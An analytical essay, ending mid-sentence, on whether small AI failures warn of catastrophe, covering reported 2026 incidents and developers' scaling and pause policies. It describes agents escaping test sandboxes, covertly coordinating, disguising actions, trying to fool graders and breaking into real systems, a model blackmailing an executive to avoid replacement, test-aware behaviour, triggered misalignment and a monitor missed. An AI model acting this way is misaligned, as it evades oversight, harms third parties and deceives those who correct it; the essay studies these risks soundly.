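No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but in 2026 the leading AI companies disclosed several serious failures on a smaller scale. These failures are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe. The same was true of the space shuttle, which had smaller failures but no disaster before the *Challenger* launch.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems, and it had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. The models ran as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in test environments that OpenAI believed were sealed off from the open internet. On July 21 OpenAI announced that agents trying to cheat on the test had got out and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

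Researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI and found that the incident was much larger than the announcement had suggested. Ajeya Cotra of METR had expected a few separate escapes, but she reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Most could already work out the test answers and were trying to learn how to fool the program that marked the test. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had disguised what it was doing. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

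By OpenAI's account, it had several chances to stop this. In late May a team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the same message board, and they decided the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI discovered they had taken control of it. Staff shut the service down, blocked the faults they had found and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day agents reached the internet through a different fault. They got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

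This resembles what Vaughan describes at NASA. People noticed each oddity, dealt with it and let the work continue. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems while attempting hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

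OpenAI had another escape on September 20, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot for help. *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI had already tightened its security after July, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements were not enough.

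### Warnings in time, or containment that already fails

One reading of these events is that the warning system worked. Nobody died, the damage was repairable, and both companies published what had happened and changed their methods. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet in July, but only 15 minutes in September. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". On this view the remedy is ordinary good practice, such as testing dangerous models on machines with no internet connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributes Anthropic's cases to the testing supply chain, since one outside supplier had built all four exercises.

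The other reading is that developers can't contain the systems they already have. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. Jackson and Ford conclude in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) that nobody responsible for frontier AI is prepared for the systems that exist now. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that within days of the attack, two members of Congress cited it when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

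Cotra calls the attack a major warning, but one that "might be the last one we get", because later agents may hide their tracks better. She also thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is her judgment, not a measurement, of how far the agents' ambition, teamwork and deception had come, and it assumes that the remaining distance is of the same kind as the distance already covered.

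The two readings mostly concern different facts. The pessimists are right about containment. Agents got past barriers OpenAI had built to contain them, and a model did so again after repairs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Harm from an unreleased model is a problem for Bostrom's plan to build a powerful system quickly and pause before launch, because the plan treats a finished system as harmless until people launch it.

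The optimists have a better case about the models' goals. Investigators found no sign that any of them was trying to do more than finish or cheat on a test. A near miss is reassuring when defenses prevented the disaster. In this case, Hugging Face's defenders deserve some credit, but the harm stayed small largely because the agents' goals did not require more. If 700 agents with the same skills had been trying to stay hidden and gain power, it is hard to say what would have stopped them.

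### How long trouble went unnoticed

The incidents also provide some evidence that a quiet period can reflect slow detection. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed until August. The company's first search missed the relevant transcripts, and staff found them only while collecting material for METR. Some of the other Anthropic cases dated from April and came to light in late July. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything. An observer in the spring of 2026 would therefore have seen a clean record even though incidents had already occurred.

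These were delays in discovery, not in the harm itself, so we can't infer from them how long a pending catastrophe would take to strike. But they suggest that if a developer waits only a month or two between models, finding no problems in that time is weak evidence of safety.

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, about 1 in 23,500, ended in a break-in. But when Anthropic later rebuilt the situation that Claude Mythos 5 had been in, the model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The break-in rate was low largely because models seldom met such a situation. If the next generation meets it more often, because people give it longer tasks and more access, the number of incidents could rise steeply without any change in how the models behave.

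### The treacherous turn

Using the record of today's systems as a guide to stronger ones assumes that good behavior carries over. MIRI worries that a hostile AI would behave well only until it was strong enough to win. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which calls this change a treacherous turn. Such a turn could happen without a malfunction or a change in the AI's goals.

He also described how people might talk themselves into trusting such a system. In his story, a driverless truck crashes, a military drone kills civilians, and investigators blame the early AI systems' poor judgment. Each smarter generation has fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Their observations are all true, but the conclusion is wrong at the one level of intelligence where it matters.

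In its July account, Anthropic cautiously drew the same inference. Of the three models in its first three cases, only the newest stopped after identifying its target as real. The company wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that three cases were too few to be confident. When researchers later restarted the newest model from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking most of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

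None of these incidents amounts to a treacherous turn. An AI that was waiting until it could win would hardly have broken into Hugging Face and left 70,000 messages behind. So the incidents are some evidence that the models of mid-2026 were not waiting in this way, but they can't rule it out for models that drew less attention, or for later ones that are better at judging when they can win.

### Models that recognize tests

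A treacherous AI has to detect when people are watching. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a safe one always behaves well, and a dangerous one behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The better a dangerous system is at recognizing tests, the less a test can reveal.

| Share of tests that a dangerous system recognizes | Chance that the system is dangerous after 10 good results | Good results needed to lower that chance to 10% |
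|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 80% | 9.7% | 10 |
| 99% | 47.5% | 219 |
| 100% | 50% | No number is enough |

The bottom row shows Bostrom's argument in its pure form. A system that fails to recognize even one test in five is much more likely to be exposed, provided the tests differ from one another. If all ten tests share a telltale sign, they count as a single test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability. Models had to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. So the models of early 2025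 were good at spotting tests but far from the bottom row. Newer models are much more capable, so the score may have changed since then.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models in a simulated company where an executive planned to replace them and emails they could read revealed that he was having an affair. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test. The runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, not assigned at random, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the gap is what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought someone was checking.

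The Claude incidents of 2026 seem to show the opposite effect. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and treated this as permission to attack. Anthropic's researchers reran it from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, and it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. They concluded that its belief was partly an excuse, because separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to judge that the internet was real.

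A model that believes it is being tested can therefore behave better or worse than it does in real use. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of the rebuilt scenarios, a clear improvement on 80%. But they did so only after correctly stating that the scenario was simulated, so their rate in real use could be well below 30%. Anthropic doesn't claim to know that rate, and it admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior this serious.

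Those tests failed because nobody had thought to try an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added that exercise. But researchers can't test for situations they haven't imagined, and a more capable model will get into more of them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A second difficulty is that training a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

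In a comparison group, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, and the broad change didn't appear. The cause was apparently what writing insecure code without telling the user implied about the writer, rather than the code itself. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase was present. The model's hostile answers then also appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have found little wrong.

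For someone judging a safe record, a small change between one model and the next can therefore matter more than a large increase in computing power. AI systems lack the smoothness that makes a steel beam predictable. OpenAI's prototype may be an example. The company trained it while agents could misuse the internal message board and reach the internet, and the model later found a new way to do both. OpenAI's account describes this sequence but doesn't prove that the training caused the behavior.

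The same sensitivity can also help, as Anthropic found when more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in situations the training had not covered. The 20% figure comes from selected questions put to a model that researchers had deliberately trained on bad examples, so it does not estimate how often ordinary development goes wrong. The experiment shows that narrow causes can produce broad changes, but not how common such changes are. Anthropic's searches of its own training data found no single cause for Mythos 5's behavior.

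### Whether the steps are getting larger

A record from small steps is a poor guide if the next step is much bigger. The most direct evidence on whether the steps are getting bigger comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside researchers access to its internal data over about 11 weeks. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

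METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research but calls that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff mostly use the models as assistants and still direct the work. In informal polls, they guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

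The main estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. Progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR puts the plausible range for the true figure at 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish told readers that publishing the evidence would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster."

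Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record of 161, according to ProPakistani. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on November 11, above the earlier trend. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 13-point gain would have taken about 11 months at the old rate, but this one took less than five. Two record scores are a short and noisy series, but the faster rise is consistent with METR's study.

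Neither measures how dangerous a point of capability is. They also measure speed rather than the size of each step, and a developer could double its speed by making twice as many steps of the old size. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At that pace each step may be modest, but there is less time for anyone to study one model before the next arrives. The January incident took longer to find than all three of those models took to finish.

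The newest advances are also out of public view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress apart from a single jump in 2026, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

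### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case against reading this record as a sign that AI is approaching a dangerous limit. They argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without a technical breakthrough or drastic limits on its development.

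"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Benchmarks track the first, but AI affects the world through the last. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals. If that is right, a jump on Epoch's index does not mean that AI has moved equally far toward danger.

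Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. An AI can do great harm only with access to money, machinery or important decisions, and people decide how much of these to hand over. A system has to do well at less important tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a system that misreads its instructions will fail at the less important tasks first. Companies that cut corners suffer for it, as Uber and Cruise did with self-driving cars. They regard deception by AI as a real engineering problem that developers should keep testing for, with help from other AI systems, but they don't accept that a system will become so intelligent that no check could work. People can also limit what a system can access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off, whatever its goals are.

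On this view, the danger threshold would instead depend on how much control people give away, and they could approach it slowly and step back. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer preparing for many kinds of failure to halting. They think a halt would concentrate AI in a few hands and make society more brittle.

The events of 2026 offer evidence both for and against the normal view. The measures its defenders recommend failed in July. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense where it needed several. Anthropic also found that the safeguards in its released products would have blocked its three main incidents. A defender of the normal view can therefore argue that developers hadn't yet taken the standard precautions.

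But the agents at OpenAI had no important job and no grant of power. They took access that nobody had given them, though Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people control that step. And the slow spread of AI through hospitals and banks doesn't limit its use inside AI companies, where METR found that it was already speeding up research. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is strongest for harms that pass through society at large, and it applies less to a threshold that a developer could cross in its own laboratory.

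### Finding faults while they are small

A related argument for continuing is that gradual release exposes faults early. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for this reason. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, argued that society and AI should develop together through many small releases, so that people can learn and adjust while the stakes are fairly low.

If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a thousand tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, while a million users with one conversation each will see it about ten times. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI's measurements had looked fine, although some testers thought the model felt slightly off. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

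That fault was frequent, visible and reversible. Gradual release works well for faults of this kind, but badly for those that appear only at a higher level of capability or that a model conceals. It also can't reveal faults in unreleased systems, like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. And where a single failure would be a catastrophe, each additional user adds another chance of it happening.

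### Whether danger is easier to see close up

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general reason to expect warning. *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) describes people as nearsighted about the future. They see the form of a danger more clearly as it gets closer, so more of the detailed work they do early goes to waste. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. His estimates allowed for people responding as the dangers grew, and he wrote that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual.

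The last few years support the first half of this. When Bostrom wrote about deceptive machines in 2014, he had none to study, whereas the investigators at OpenAI could read what 1,200 of them had written to each other. Ord still thought that some work has to start early, such as building a field of researchers and setting its direction, because it takes years to produce results.

Seeing a danger more clearly also doesn't show where it begins. Nobody can tell from the Hugging Face transcripts how close a loss of control is, and Cotra's estimate of "more than 50%" is an informed guess. The danger might even become harder to see again near the limit, if models learn to hide what they do. There are early signs of this. In July, investigators spotted small trials of disguised commands but could not rule out more extensive ones that were harder to detect. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on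 the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

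## Whether developers and rivals stop at a line drawn in advance

A climber can work out where to stop, recognize the place when she reaches it and still keep climbing. Promising to stop is easy while the line is far away. By the time she arrives, she has spent years getting there, the next step is worth more, and a rival may be about to pass her. Ulysses knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear them. Several AI companies have tried a looser commitment by publishing policies that name capability levels in advance and the safeguards they will need at each one.

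### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Each level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, required stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready, according to the original policy as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

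The policy did affect what the company built. In a retrospective post, Anthropic (2026) writes that having to comply pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. It applied the safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a level. But it could do this alone and at a reasonable cost, so this tested the promise only mildly.

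Anthropic also loosened some of the terms as its models improved. The first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed figure because it couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from that level, and it extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a plausible reason for each change, such as that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. NASA's managers also had plausible reasons each time they accepted a little more damage to the shuttle's O-rings. But some rules are badly written at first, and a company that never corrected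 them would not be safer.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote the policy. According to Firstpost, the company told reporters it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that the levels turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The level for AI that speeds up AI research was also ambiguous. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic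 (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level but admitted that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

The second reason was that governments had been slow to act. The third was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that kept the old promise might therefore have had to stop for years.

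Competition made such a wait look pointless. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

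Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts Kaplan's logic and finds it more worrying than hypocrisy. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, though the post doesn't claim that the money caused the change. It argues that the most safety-focused company in the industry had sound reasons for removing its self-imposed limit, so nobody should expect limits of this kind to survive competition.

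The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it can match them. But the policy includes no such commitment when a careless rival is close behind, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

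Some of the original framework has survived in law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that company policies of this kind became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Those rules require developers to publish how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks, which is much weaker than a requirement to stop.

### The threshold Anthropic met

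The February policy also set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would reach it when a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, so doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to meet the threshold.

Even with a numerical threshold, it was hard to tell when Anthropic had crossed the line. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's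 own indicators.

In November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded the company had already crossed the threshold in its policy. But the policy's baseline is the progress of 2018 to 2024, so a doubling from METR's baseline may not be a doubling under the policy.

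Anthropic's position changed within days. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes an amended securities filing in which the company said it might soon reach the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed past acceleration promptly. In another amended filing, on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models.

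Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast is cautious because it avoids waiting for proof that might come too late. But meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. By that point, it had planned to have much stronger security, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic checks on its models' behavior, and to publish the results for outside experts to review. It also recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, but it says it can't promise to meet that standard alone.

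Anthropic remains free to pause, as it made clear in April, and its six-week delay in training the next model shows that it will sometimes hold back without being forced. But it is also under strong pressure to continue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as a plan to build self-improving AI, with a warning to investors that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company in that position would have a lot to lose by stopping at a threshold for AI-accelerated research, because its business plan requires crossing that threshold.

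Letting a developer measure its own distance from the line is also a problem. METR's access to internal data helps, but McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks and earn rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

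These pauses were responses to escapes, not to a capability level that OpenAI had named in advance. They show that a leading company will stop when something has visibly gone wrong and the repair takes days or weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes what it changed before resuming. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An incident is a useful trigger because nobody has to argue about whether it happened, but waiting for one doesn't help if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

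The pauses also don't show what OpenAI would do if stopping meant falling a year behind. It may face that choice soon. In November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

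Staff at the companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse of a released product, but it would do little to keep a company from crossing a danger threshold in its own laboratory. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The report doesn't give the number of employees who hold these views, and those who have doubts may not have the authority to stop development.

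### Several climbers, one threshold

Anthropic dropped its promise mainly because other companies were climbing too. A small game shows when this should matter. Four companies each choose, once and at the same time, how many steps to take, from 0 to 10. A company earns 1 point for each step it takes. If the total number of steps reaches the threshold, every company loses 20 points.

If everyone knows that the threshold is at 13, the companies can stop at a total of 12, with three steps each. Any company that took a fourth step would gain 1 point and lose 20, so nobody has to enforce the arrangement.

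Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the 40 totals from 13 to 52. Each step beyond 12 raises the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, which lowers every company's expected score by half a point. The company taking the step gains a whole point, so it goes ahead, even though the four companies together lose 2 points to gain 1. Since every company reasons this way, each takes all ten steps. Their total of 40 carries a 70% chance of catastrophe, and each company's expected score is −4 points, compared with 3 if they had all stopped at 12, the last total they knew to be safe.

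How much uncertainty does it take to cause this? It depends on how many totals the threshold could be at.

| Totals from 13 up where the threshold could be | Expected loss to the company taking the next step | Expected loss to all four | Should it take the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | No |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | No |
| 40 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes for the company, no for the group |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes for both |

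When the range is narrower than 20 totals, fear of the threshold can keep every company from advancing. Between 20 and 80, each company gains by advancing, but the group loses. Above 80, the group gains too, but only because the table leaves out the other people a catastrophe would harm.

A known threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the other three companies are all going to take ten steps, the fourth can't prevent the catastrophe and may as well take ten too. Each company therefore needs to believe that the others will stop before it has reason to stop itself. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors fits this situation, because a company can make such a promise even if it trusts nobody. But if all four made the same promise, they could keep it either by all stopping or by all taking ten steps.

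Public statements might help developers settle on stopping. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. In the game, such statements are enough if everyone knows where the threshold is, but if it could be at any of 40 totals, a company that fully believed its rivals would still gain by advancing.

### What people do in the laboratory

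The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this prediction with real money. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put people in groups of ten. Each person could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Buying chips represented cutting emissions, so players had to contribute enough to avoid the catastrophe, whereas AI developers would avoid it by holding back.

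The experiment had four treatments. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips and that missing the target would cost €15. Others knew the target but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A third set knew the loss but had a target that could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The last set knew neither exactly.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Groups that knew the target generally cooperated, but when the target was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe became nearly certain. The arithmetic is the same as in the game with four companies. If a group is one chip short of a known target, a player can spend €1 on the missing chip and avoid losing €15. If the target is somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With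 the €0.05 return on every chip, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that may cost €1, while the group as a whole gains €2.

Before contributing, members could propose a target for the group and pledge their own contributions. Groups with an uncertain threshold still proposed ambitious targets, then failed to meet them. Barrett and Dannenberg thought this explained why countries agree on goals for limiting climate change and then act as if the danger did not exist. It is also a reason to be cautious about joint statements from AI companies, which may be sincere and still have little effect.

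In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. People almost always crossed it when the range of possible thresholds was wider than a certain width, but often avoided it when the range was narrower. With the payoffs from the first experiment, fear of the threshold is enough reason to buy a €1 chip only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, because the chip saves its buyer less than €1 when the range is wider.

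So modest progress in locating a threshold may not change anyone's behavior, while a little more could change it a great deal. Research on where AI becomes dangerous could therefore turn a race into a situation where rivals want to stop, a benefit the single-climber models miss. But nobody can yet locate AI's threshold nearly precisely enough. The ten participants also played for small sums, without inspections or penalties. Two or three leading AI developers might find it easier to trust one another than ten players would.

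A recent model suggests that the problem gets worse as the threshold approaches. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) models regions that can join or leave a coalition to cut emissions, while the chance of a tipping event rises with temperature. The threat gives every region a reason to cut emissions, but also makes it more attractive to stay outside the coalition and benefit from the members' cuts. In the simulations, the second effect is stronger, so the coalition shrinks and total emissions rise.

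A coalition can be held together by rewarding members, for instance with shared technology, or by penalizing outsiders. In the model, both methods sustain coalitions of about the same size, but rewards leave the regions better off overall, while penalties cut emissions more. For AI, the equivalents might be giving countries that join access to a shared stock of chips and safety research, or banning chip sales to those that don't. A tipping event in the model only increases the damage from warming, so its results may apply less to a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

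### When the threat is enough

The economist Florian Diekert reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Threatening Thresholds?* (2017). In his model, several users share a resource that renews fully each period but collapses for good if their total use exceeds a threshold. They know that their past level of use was safe, but they don't know where the threshold is.

If that safe level is valuable enough, all the users can stay there voluntarily, which is also the best outcome for the group. Nobody tries a higher level, because each user would lose everything if the attempt failed. If the safe level is worth less, the users move together, once, to a higher, untested level, and they go further the less the safe level is worth. If it is worth very little, they use up the whole resource immediately.

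Diekert's users restrain themselves because they could lose much more than they could gain. The same is true in the game with four companies. With 40 possible thresholds, each company advances if it would lose 20 points in a catastrophe, but stopping at 12 becomes stable again if it would lose more than 40. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore prevents cooperation only when each player's loss is too small to offset it.

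An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would certainly be a large enough loss to justify stopping, since the people running the companies would die too, but they have to believe in the danger. A chief executive who thinks the threshold doesn't exist, or that her own company would handle it well, sees a small expected loss and keeps going. One who shares Losey's view of civilization is like the users in Diekert's model who take everything at once. Restraint is also only one possible outcome in Diekert's model, and users who expect others to grab the resource will grab it too.

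People could instead agree on an artificial line that is easy to see, such as Aguirre's cap on computing power, so that everyone knows where to stop. But stepping slightly over it doesn't cause a catastrophe, so fear alone won't keep anyone behind it, and somebody has to detect and respond to violations.

### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) bears on how long such a system of detection and response could hold. It extends Gan's model of pacing to two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the supply of these ideas gradually runs out as the follower closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

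A leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without being overtaken. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. A joint pause can also last longer, and two years would lower the chance to 7%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish the climb ends the danger from both. If the follower continues until it also finishes, the chance after a two-year pause is 79%.

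Slowing down alone can be worse than not slowing down. A risk ceiling in the leading country lowers the risk from that country's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. This happens because the leader slows most at the highest capability levels, where the follower can catch up with less safety knowledge. Reserving a quarter of computing power for safety and a twentieth for capability research lowers the global risk to 41%. A country choosing among the pacing rules discussed earlier therefore needs to know whether its rival will follow them.

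In Gan's payoffs for a joint pause, each country gets 2.5 if both cooperate and 1.0 if they race openly. If one secretly advances while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country would advance whatever it expected the other to do. With monitoring, a country that catches the other in time restarts its own program, and both get 1.0.

If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

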